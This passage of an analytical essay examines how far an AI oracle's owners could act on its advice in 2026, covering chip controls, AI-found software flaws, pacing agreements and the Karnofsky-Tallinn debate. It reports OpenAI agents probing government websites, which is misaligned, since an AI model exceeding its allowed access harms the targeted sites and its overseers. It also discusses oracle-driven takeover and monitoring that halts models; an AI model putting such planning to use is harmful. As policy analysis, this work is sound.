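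Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the tracking bill and two others on the day of Huang's testimony. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last legislator whose approval was needed. One of the other two bills would stop sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series to China for at least eighteen months and restrict remote access by law. The third would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied, with White House support, to remove a related measure from the defence bill. Congress had not passed the new package by 4 December 2026.

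### Evidence of an effect

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it knew of was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China. Its data covered only a small part of the world's AI chips. Epoch counted chips by location, so chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia did not count toward China's share.

China's own factories could not make up the difference. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei's output may have grown considerably since, but the controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder to expand production of the best chips.

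The gap between Chinese and American AI models is much smaller than the gap in the number of chips. Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. Kimi K3's results suggest that the gap was still a matter of months in the summer of 2026. The true gap may be larger, because benchmarks can overstate how well a model does everyday work, and comparisons of released models leave out unreleased ones.

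Chinese developers have partly made up for their shortage of chips with distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that this could undercut the chip controls. If a state restricts only hardware, its own companies may therefore still supply rivals with much of the capability they would have gained from the chips.

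The latest evidence is hard to attribute to chip controls alone, because OpenAI and Anthropic have also been making distillation harder. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November date for a flagship model partly because of these safeguards. The rule on remote access could push the release into 2027. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

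Moonshot's forecast could mean less frequent releases or slower progress. If each release still catches up as far as before, the company's newest model will be six months old on average instead of three, so its average lag will grow by only about three months. If Moonshot instead takes a year to make the progress it used to make in six months, it will fall another six months behind every year. The forecast also depends on a complete chip cut-off, and Chinese companies have found a way around every earlier export rule.

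### Whether the controls worked

Supporters say the controls have gained the United States months or years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave this view some support in 2024 when he said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes how badly the combined limits on chips and distillation could hurt Chinese developers. If a partial cut-off left them seven months behind, a tighter one might have left them further behind.

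The effect of the export controls is uncertain because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unlimited chips. They might have caught up, or they might have trailed by about as much for other reasons, such as having less money. Stuxnet's effect on Iran is uncertain for the same reason.

Critics say that the controls leaked and that the government traded them away, and the record largely supports them. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said in September 2026 that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that the Biden administration had let critical technology flow overseas and that Trump's controls were the most rigorous in modern history. Both criticisms had some merit, since Biden's officials did not restrict chip rental and Trump's officials approved H200 exports before they restricted rental.

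Some critics also argue that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. China had been spending heavily on this since 2014, before the controls, but they gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy from Huawei. Chinese demand for Nvidia's H200 has been weak. Beijing has discouraged companies from buying it, and sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The critics' argument is in tension with the complaint about leaks, because a Chinese developer that can easily smuggle or rent Nvidia chips has less need of Huawei's.

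The controls probably slowed Chinese developers, most likely by months, and would have slowed them more if officials had closed the gaps sooner. But after four years the controls had not stopped any leading Chinese developer, and they were never meant to restrain American ones.

A few extra months could still matter greatly to an oracle's owners. If their lead were only three months, another three would double it. But they would have to use that time for something more lasting, because the controls weaken as China learns to make its own chips. The controls also last only as long as a government wants them to, and even the ban now before Congress would guarantee them for only eighteen months.

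## Fixing the software flaws that AI models found in 2026

American export controls on chips moved slowly partly because Nvidia, allied governments and Chinese developers had reasons to resist them. Software repair involves much less conflict, because the people who maintain a program usually want to fix its security flaws. A good report shows them where a flaw is and how to reproduce it. In 2026 AI models found so many flaws that repairing them tested how fast people can act on specific, checkable advice they want to follow.

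The models were agents that ran experiments and chose what to try next, so their discoveries are a poor guide to what an oracle could find. But a person who receives a bug report has the same work to do whoever wrote it, so how people responded to the reports is relevant to what an oracle's owners could achieve.

Much of the evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in April 2026. It gave about fifty organisations that maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), these partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in a month. Outsiders cannot see how many the partners have fixed. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain, and publishes the results.

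### From a report to a fix

The totals in the table come from the dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks flaws in open-source software.

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| AI models find a possible flaw | 37,966 | Very little |
| A security firm reviews it | 6,376 | Reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is |
| The firm confirms it | 6,009 | Write a report for the maintainers |
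| The maintainers receive a report | 5,087 | Decide which reports to send first |
| The maintainers respond | 3,635 | Separate real flaws from false alarms |
| The maintainers release a fix | 629 | Write the fix and check that it breaks nothing else |
| Users install the fix | Unknown | Test it and arrange downtime |

The first delay comes before maintainers learn of a flaw. Anthropic sent maintainers 5,087 reports, but 3,225 of those had no outside review, so maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed flaws. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known, but Anthropic says many are waiting because nobody has had time to report them. It calls human review "the rate limiting step".

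Repairs are slower still. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) had recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes by 22 May. Over the next 164 days, the totals grew by 3,491 reports and 532 fixes, or about 149 reports and 23 fixes a week. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 outstanding flaws, even if nobody reported any more. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are false alarms, some real bugs are not worth fixing, and Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes. If half the outstanding reports needed no repair, fixing the other half would still take nearly two years.

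Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but that average presumably covers only the 75 flaws they had already patched, out of 530 serious ones reported. Many of the rest were still within the 90 days that researchers customarily allow before they publish a flaw. That period had long passed by November. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers had fixed only about 39 percent of those reports in more than five months.

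VulnCheck's critical report *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells data on software flaws. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the lower count to a narrower category in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every fix that Anthropic knows maintainers have released. The larger figure better reflects how many flaws have been fixed, but it is still only 12 percent of the reports.

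### Whether better reports would help

Some of the advice was wrong or exaggerated. The security firms reviewed only about a sixth of the flaws and judged 94 percent of those to be real. They counted a bug as real even if its maintainers were unlikely to fix it, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code.

The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, had a particularly poor experience. Cornelißen says they spent hours in May checking five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview and confirmed only one minor flaw. VulnCheck looked at 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl's developers had published, and found that they had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and not yet assessed the other nine.

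Deciding whether a bug is a security flaw can also require knowledge that is not in the code. Górny (2026) describes this problem in *The next circle of security hell*, drawing on his experience packaging software for the Linux system Gentoo. A bug that makes a program very slow may be harmless on a laptop but let an attacker shut down a public server, so the maintainer has to know how people use the program. When a report includes a fix, the maintainer still has to check that the fix works and does not introduce a new fault.

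Better advice could save much of this effort. Cornelißen's project, KIberschutz, also uses AI to look for flaws, but its staff check each one and include a demonstration that maintainers can repeat. It had reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers had fixed 80 percent of them. The project is tiny compared with Anthropic's and may have chosen more responsive maintainers. Still, its results suggest that an oracle that gave accurate reports and stated its uncertainty would get more flaws fixed than one that sent maintainers every suspected flaw.

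Who owns the code also affects how quickly flaws are fixed. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, or about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week in the open-source projects. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own code and not depending on volunteers. The comparison is rough, since nobody has said how many companies took part or how hard their flaws were to fix. But it fits the view that people act on advice fastest when they have the authority and staff to do so.

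The shortage of maintainers is therefore partly a knowledge limit and partly an execution limit. An oracle could reduce the maintainers' work by sorting the reports and writing good fixes, but someone would still have to take responsibility for changing software that other people rely on. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

### The withdrawal of HAWK

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it and eight other schemes as standards that would withstand quantum computers. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview had developed in about 60 hours with occasional guidance from one researcher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the cost at about $100,000.

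HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of recovering a secret key hidden in a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions. Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the lattice that reduces recovering the key to a problem of about half the original size. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a target for researchers, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions remained far too hard to break in practice, but were much less secure than the designers had claimed.

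The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, after confirming that the attack worked. Doubling the key size would have restored the lost security but made HAWK uncompetitive.

The designers had longer than a day, because Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, but they still took at most two months. The attack was easy to check, since Anthropic's code can recover a working HAWK-256 key in under four hours on a large server and sign a message with it. The designers also didn't have to persuade any users to change their systems. Mattsson (2026), in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, thought NIST was unlikely to publish final standards from that part of its competition until around 2030.

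Anthropic published a second attack that day, against a weakened version of AES, a standard encryption method. This attack was much harder to check because running it would require an impossibly large amount of data. The model took a week to devise it, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, and specialists might have needed less time.

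### Installing fixes on working systems

People had to respond very differently to flaws in software already in use. In August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found severe flaws in PHP, a programming language used by as many as 70 percent of websites. PHP's developers disclosed the flaws on 21 October, the Wall Street Journal reported in *AI Just Found a Bug* (McMillan, 2026). Governments and companies around the world took websites offline that day, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026).

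After about two months of private work, many organisations acted within hours. They were frightened, and each could switch off its own website without waiting for a patch or asking anyone abroad. They had to act quickly because attackers were exploiting the flaws within days, and the National Security Agency (NSA) told organisations to patch immediately or go offline.

Administrators normally prefer to wait before installing patches. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) recalls that when he ran technology for the city of Chicago, and later for a hedge fund, he routinely let patches "bake in" while other organisations installed them and found out whether they broke anything. He thinks waiting is now too risky for companies. They also have many more patches to install. Microsoft alone fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November.

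A fix may not be available in the version that people use. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses flaws that developers have repaired in a project's main code but not in a released version. Anyone who checked only the main code would think these flaws were fixed.

Installing fixes quickly also carries risks. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), describes a series of failures in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services went down on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA all had outages over the following four days. The government and the companies said there was no evidence linking the outages to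 one another or to a cyberattack.

Of these failures, only the NSA's has a reported connection to flaws that AI helped find. The agency said an internal classified network was offline during scheduled routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". The two accounts may describe the same work. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause.

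The outages are therefore weak evidence that the rush to repair AI-found flaws is doing widespread harm, though Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the PHP repairs caused some limited outages and delays. Microsoft's failure also shows why administrators like to test even ordinary fixes, since Microsoft's fix contained a defect that went unnoticed for months.

### Keeping dangerous findings secret

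A fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Researchers who find a flaw therefore usually wait about 45 days after a patch appears before publishing the details, so that users have time to install the patch. AI is making this delay less useful. Google reported in November that attackers were using language models to reverse-engineer patches. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's similar argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack.

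Anthropic and OpenAI chose much stricter secrecy for a more serious discovery. In a joint statement on 5 December, they disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

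This secrecy keeps attackers from learning how to carry out the attack, but other organisations must replace their encryption without seeing why. They can do so because replacement standards already exist and only need installing. Advice given for secret reasons would be harder to follow if it also required people to invent something.

Anthropic and OpenAI know what is wrong and have strong reasons to fix it. They had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. Knowing about the danger has evidently shortened the schedule a great deal. But if they finish at the end of June, almost seven months will have passed since the statement, and more since the discovery.

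### How far repair predicts action against rivals

HAWK's withdrawal would fit within even a three-month lead over rival developers, and the two companies' change of encryption would fit within a two-year lead. The open-source repairs might not fit within either. Nearly everyone involved wanted the flaws fixed, so these differences seem to depend less on willingness than on how many people had to act and whether they controlled the system that needed changing. An oracle's owners should therefore prefer a plan that one office can carry out to one that needs thousands of organisations to act, even if all of them agree with it.

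Stopping rivals could take less time than repairing software. A government could close three data centres on its own territory with far fewer people than it takes to update PHP around the world. It could also hire more staff, whereas an open-source project may depend on one tired volunteer. Leaders who expected a catastrophe might act as fast as the website owners did in October.

In most other ways, though, repairing software is easier than stopping a rival developer. Unlike a rival, a flaw can't hide or retaliate while people work on it. An administrator can also try a patch on one machine and remove it if it fails, whereas nobody can undo an attack on a data centre. Hackers are the closest equivalent to rivals here, and they reacted quickly. NPR's *Hacking attempts rise after flaws found in program* (2026) appeared two days after the PHP disclosure.

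A plan against rivals would also be harder to check than the attack on HAWK, which the designers could test by running a program. The AES attack is a closer comparison, but even that was easier to check because the mathematics stayed the same while the researchers worked. If an oracle's owners also needed a month to decide whether to trust its plan, they would use up a third of a three-month lead before anyone started to carry it out.

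## Attempts to slow AI development by agreement and law in 2026

A law or treaty can slow rival developers without secrecy or sabotage, because people can negotiate it in public and courts or inspectors can enforce it. People had an unusually good chance to try this in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted everyone to slow down. The table lists the main attempts and what each required.

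| Date | Attempt | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees publish a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | None |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei calls for a slowdown, and rival chief executives agree | Anthropic promises to admit outside evaluators |
| September | Two members of Congress introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | None unless it becomes law |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | A "morally binding" promise of controls and audits |
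| 9 November | Six countries and ten companies sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | A promise of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| 23 November | The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asks countries for a global framework within a year | None |
| 30 November | Amodei outlines a law to limit the speed of AI development | Anthropic adopts a weaker version, which it can drop |

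None of the seven has so far put a new legal duty on an AI developer.

More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies signed the July letter. They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

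By September the companies were discussing a slowdown. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he was not asking anyone to stop training models.

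Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own. Amodei's other steps required companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, and their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

Neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). On 29 September Trump had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign a one-page accord that relied on the companies to police themselves. They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord created no legally binding rules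 (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). That same day Trump signed an order telling the government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". He could evidently act quickly when he wanted to, so the accord was weak mainly because he preferred it that way.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objects in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would make existing systems illegal. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January (Parekh, *Pacing 2.0,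 and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, 2026), but Trump could veto either bill. Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him.

The signers of the Paris Call accepted no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

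Guterres called for countries to agree on AI oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). But if the length of tasks that leading models can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in that time. States also take time to ratify a treaty after agreeing on it. Even the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer and was ratified quickly, came into force more than fifteen months after the first countries signed it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

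### Stopping oneself and stopping others

OpenAI stopped its own work much faster than any of these measures could have done. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September 2026 and resumed on 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company had found its agents probing government websites, and that this was its second pause in three months. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

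In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company can do this because it owns or rents the computers, employs the engineers and can see what its models are doing. It doesn't need outsiders to agree, and its staff aren't trying to hide the work. But OpenAI's order has no effect on Anthropic's computers, let alone a Chinese company's. To stop a rival, OpenAI would have to persuade it or find a government willing and able to force it.

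A company that stops alone cannot count on others to follow. In August OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, while Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. OpenAI also took on an expense that its rivals did not have to bear. Its new monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

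Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory may prefer that everyone slow down, but may still do better for itself by continuing, whatever the others do. To escape, even laboratories that understand the dilemma perfectly need a way to check on one another and a penalty for cheating. An oracle could help design the checks, but someone else would have to impose the penalty.

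Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. Acting alone, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to *Dario's "Pacing 2.0", a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The difference gives a rough idea of how much the dilemma matters, since it suggests that Anthropic would wait four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait too.

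Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei notes that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up half its lead. He calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic could abandon them if its rivals took advantage.

### The proposed speed limit and its critics

Amodei's November plan would apply only to companies whose models are at or near the frontier of capability. They would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, and give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. The government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run. Companies could not go beyond certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still rejects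 a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

The waiting period would slow companies only modestly. Suppose a company would otherwise produce a much stronger model every six months and could make no progress while it waited. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to nine months and reduce the pace by a third, and a 14-day wait would reduce it by about 7 percent. The real effect would be smaller because engineers could keep working with the previous model.

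David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports. He meant that companies were seeking rules for their own benefit. The worry is reasonable, because a rich company can pay for audits more easily than a poor one, and a challenger would come under the new rules just as it caught up with the leaders.

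Small companies would be exempt. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company that wanted protection from regulators and lawsuits would normally ask for the opposite. But Amodei also supports three bills to tighten controls on chips, which would hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

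*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Amodei. They may all be worried, they may all expect to profit from the limits, or both. Their motives matter less than whether the rules would make AI safer, which outsiders can judge.

Other critics think the companies are offering too little. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry should not regulate itself, particularly when Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't.

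The November plan partly answers Karpf because it would let the government block training if Congress passed it. Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts that even careful companies can make superintelligence safe enough this way.

### A detailed proposal for an international halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of superintelligent AI, perhaps for decades. Its members could keep using existing AI but could not train much stronger systems. Critch prefers this kind of shared process to a pivotal act by one laboratory.

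Under the agreement, developers would need approval and monitoring to train a model with more than 10²² arithmetic operations, and could not use more than 10²⁴. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

States would also ban anyone from keeping more than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 running at half its top speed can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. But 1,600 hidden chips, which would have cost about $50 million, could reach the upper threshold in a week. Inspectors would therefore need to find a secret data centre before training began there.

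Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections of suspicious sites. New chips would be easier to track because only a few companies make them. Inspectors would have continuing access to the monitored data centres to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Engineers would meanwhile try to build tamper-resistant devices into the chips to do some of this checking.

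States would also restrict research into better training methods, since these would let developers build stronger systems without exceeding the limits.

Scher and colleagues expect most states to join under American and Chinese influence, encouraged by security guarantees and access to AI for permitted uses. Reluctant states could face economic sanctions. The draft agreement does not need secrecy, but it could still lead to an attack on a data centre. If a state or company seemed to be building superintelligence despite the agreement, members would be allowed to sabotage the project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force.

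| Step | What people still need to know | Whose consent, or what force, it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Form the coalition | Very little | The American and Chinese governments |
| Find existing chips | Where owners have hidden them | Searches at home, and inspections or spying abroad |
| Track new chips | Very little | Chipmakers and their governments |
| Check how owners use chips | How to make reliable tamper-resistant devices | Access to data centres |
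| Limit training | How much is dangerous | Laws and prosecutions |
| Restrict research | Which research is dangerous | Laws that researchers obey |
| Stop a violator | Where the project is | Sanctions, sabotage or war |

An oracle could help most with the devices and the training limits. But inspectors could begin without the devices, so the missing technology does not prevent an agreement. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but that states lack the political will to adopt it, which is an execution limit.

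The technical problem is also likely to become harder if states wait, as chips spread and developers learn to do more with each one.

### The fear that a rival state would continue

Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he does not want to lose benefits of AI such as new medicines. MIRI's researchers accept much of the concern about authoritarian states. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China agreed to stop but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, someone else might catch up in only a couple of years. The researchers admit that their plan would give up the American lead and might expose sensitive information to inspectors, but they think avoiding extinction justifies these drawbacks.

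Yoshua Bengio rejects the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he writes that neither country is prepared to build such a system safely. If he is right, both have a reason to stop, but either might continue anyway. Bengio recalls the failure of the Baruch Plan and does not expect enough government regulation in time.

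The fear of China is a weaker objection to Amodei's speed limit than to a long halt. He estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. A single 90-day wait would fit within that lead, though several in a row might not. Amodei argues that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States has other ways to slow China, such as chip controls. A ten-year halt would outlast any such lead, so it would need China's consent or a way to force China to stop.

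The US and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate a little. Amodei welcomes steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would let each government warn the other about an accident, but it would not require either to stop its companies from training the next model.

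## The debate over whether a person carrying out an AI's plans forms an agent

If an oracle's owners overcame these delays and carried out its plans faithfully, critics would raise their other complaint, that the people and the oracle together are the kind of agent its designers wanted to avoid. Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn argued over an early version of this problem in a phone call and six weeks of emails (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky doubted the value of the Singularity Institute, the research group now called MIRI, while Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, defended it. Dario Amodei was also on the call.

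Tallinn worried about an AI that would improve itself by rewriting its own code. Karnofsky thought a powerful AI would not need to. Computers had overtaken people at arithmetic almost overnight by following methods that people already understood, and he thought the same could happen with prediction. On 18 May he emailed Tallinn a short program for a planner modelled on Google Maps. It has seven steps:

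1. Read the user's request and turn it into a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how well it meets the request.
2. Take an action from a list of all possible actions.
3. Predict what would happen if somebody took that action, using a fixed body of data.
4. Score the predicted outcome.
5. If the score is the highest so far, remember the action as the leader.
6. Repeat for every other action on the list.
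7. Report the leading action to the user.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step required abilities that people and computers didn't already have. He imagined copying the brain's method of prediction and running it on better hardware with more data. The first step only had to understand a request as well as a person can. The last would break the action into parts and show what would probably happen at different times and under different assumptions. The program does not carry out actions, collect new data or change its code.

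He asked Tallinn which part was dangerous. Tallinn chose the prediction step, which he later called "a rug" that hid all the potential problems. A predictor might take over more computers to work out a hard answer. Tallinn also had an objection that applies even if the predictions are honest and making them does no harm.

### From a master program to a committee

Tallinn pointed out that somebody could connect the oracle to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for what to do next and then does it. In his example, the program queries the oracle for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The program needs no intelligence because the oracle supplies it. Tallinn concluded that a safe oracle is unstable, since one careless or malicious person could turn it into a powerful optimiser, a system that pushes the world towards whatever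 outcome scores highest. Karnofsky replied that this was probably true, but that a program that could only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied human.

That reply is not very reassuring, because a human can do the master program's job. Suppose five directors ask an oracle every Monday how to hold back a rival. Their staff carry out the answer and report the results on Friday, and the operators add the report to the oracle's data. Karnofsky's program works from fixed data each time it runs, but the directors update the data between runs. They also have money, lawyers and employees, so they can do many things that a stream of data cannot.

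| | Master program | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Could ask many questions a second | Asks one question a week |
| Refusal | Carries out every answer | Can reject an answer or stop asking |
| Conscience | Has none | Members may object to hurting people |
| Leaks | Keeps no secrets from its operators, but tells nobody else | Any member or employee may talk |
| Choice of plan | Relies on the oracle's search | Relies on the oracle's search |

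Refusal and conscience are a good defence against obviously monstrous plans. A committee would not agree to remove the world's oxygen, for example. The essay *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, which are to kill everybody or to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a person who saw both would choose the second.

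*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, which paraphrases a conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, argues that the danger lies in the search for a plan. According to this argument, most plans that would succeed at something very hard, such as curing cancer, involve gaining power and resources, and most ways of doing that are bad for people. This would be true of a list of plans whether or not an AI carried any of them out. People could read the list and reject the bad plans, but they are less likely to reject a plan whose harm they cannot see. They might also have to read a great many before finding a good one, and might not recognise it.

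Nobody has counted the possible plans, so the claim about "most" of them is a guess. The oracle's owners can also ask it to give lower scores to plans that hurt people. But the argument applies more strongly to plans for stopping rivals than to plans for curing cancer, because a plan to stop rivals has to give somebody power over them.

### Karnofsky's worry about the user

Karnofsky was more worried about a person using the oracle to gain control of the world than about somebody connecting it to a master program. He thought the planner would be safe with a well-meaning user, particularly one who let others impose checks and balances. But he thought a greedy user would ask for superweapons, and that a one-day lead in switching on the system could then be decisive. He later wrote that he would feel fairly confident of having at least a week's head start, which would be plenty of time. Tallinn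 agreed that someone might use an oracle to take over the world, but thought a bug or an ambiguous question might lead that person to destroy the world by accident.

A week seems far too short. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not gain control of the Soviet Union. An oracle might design a new weapon in an afternoon, but its user would still need a factory to make it and people willing to use it. The practical limits that make it hard to stop a rival would also hold back a would-be dictator, although a ruler who already commanded an army would face fewer of them.

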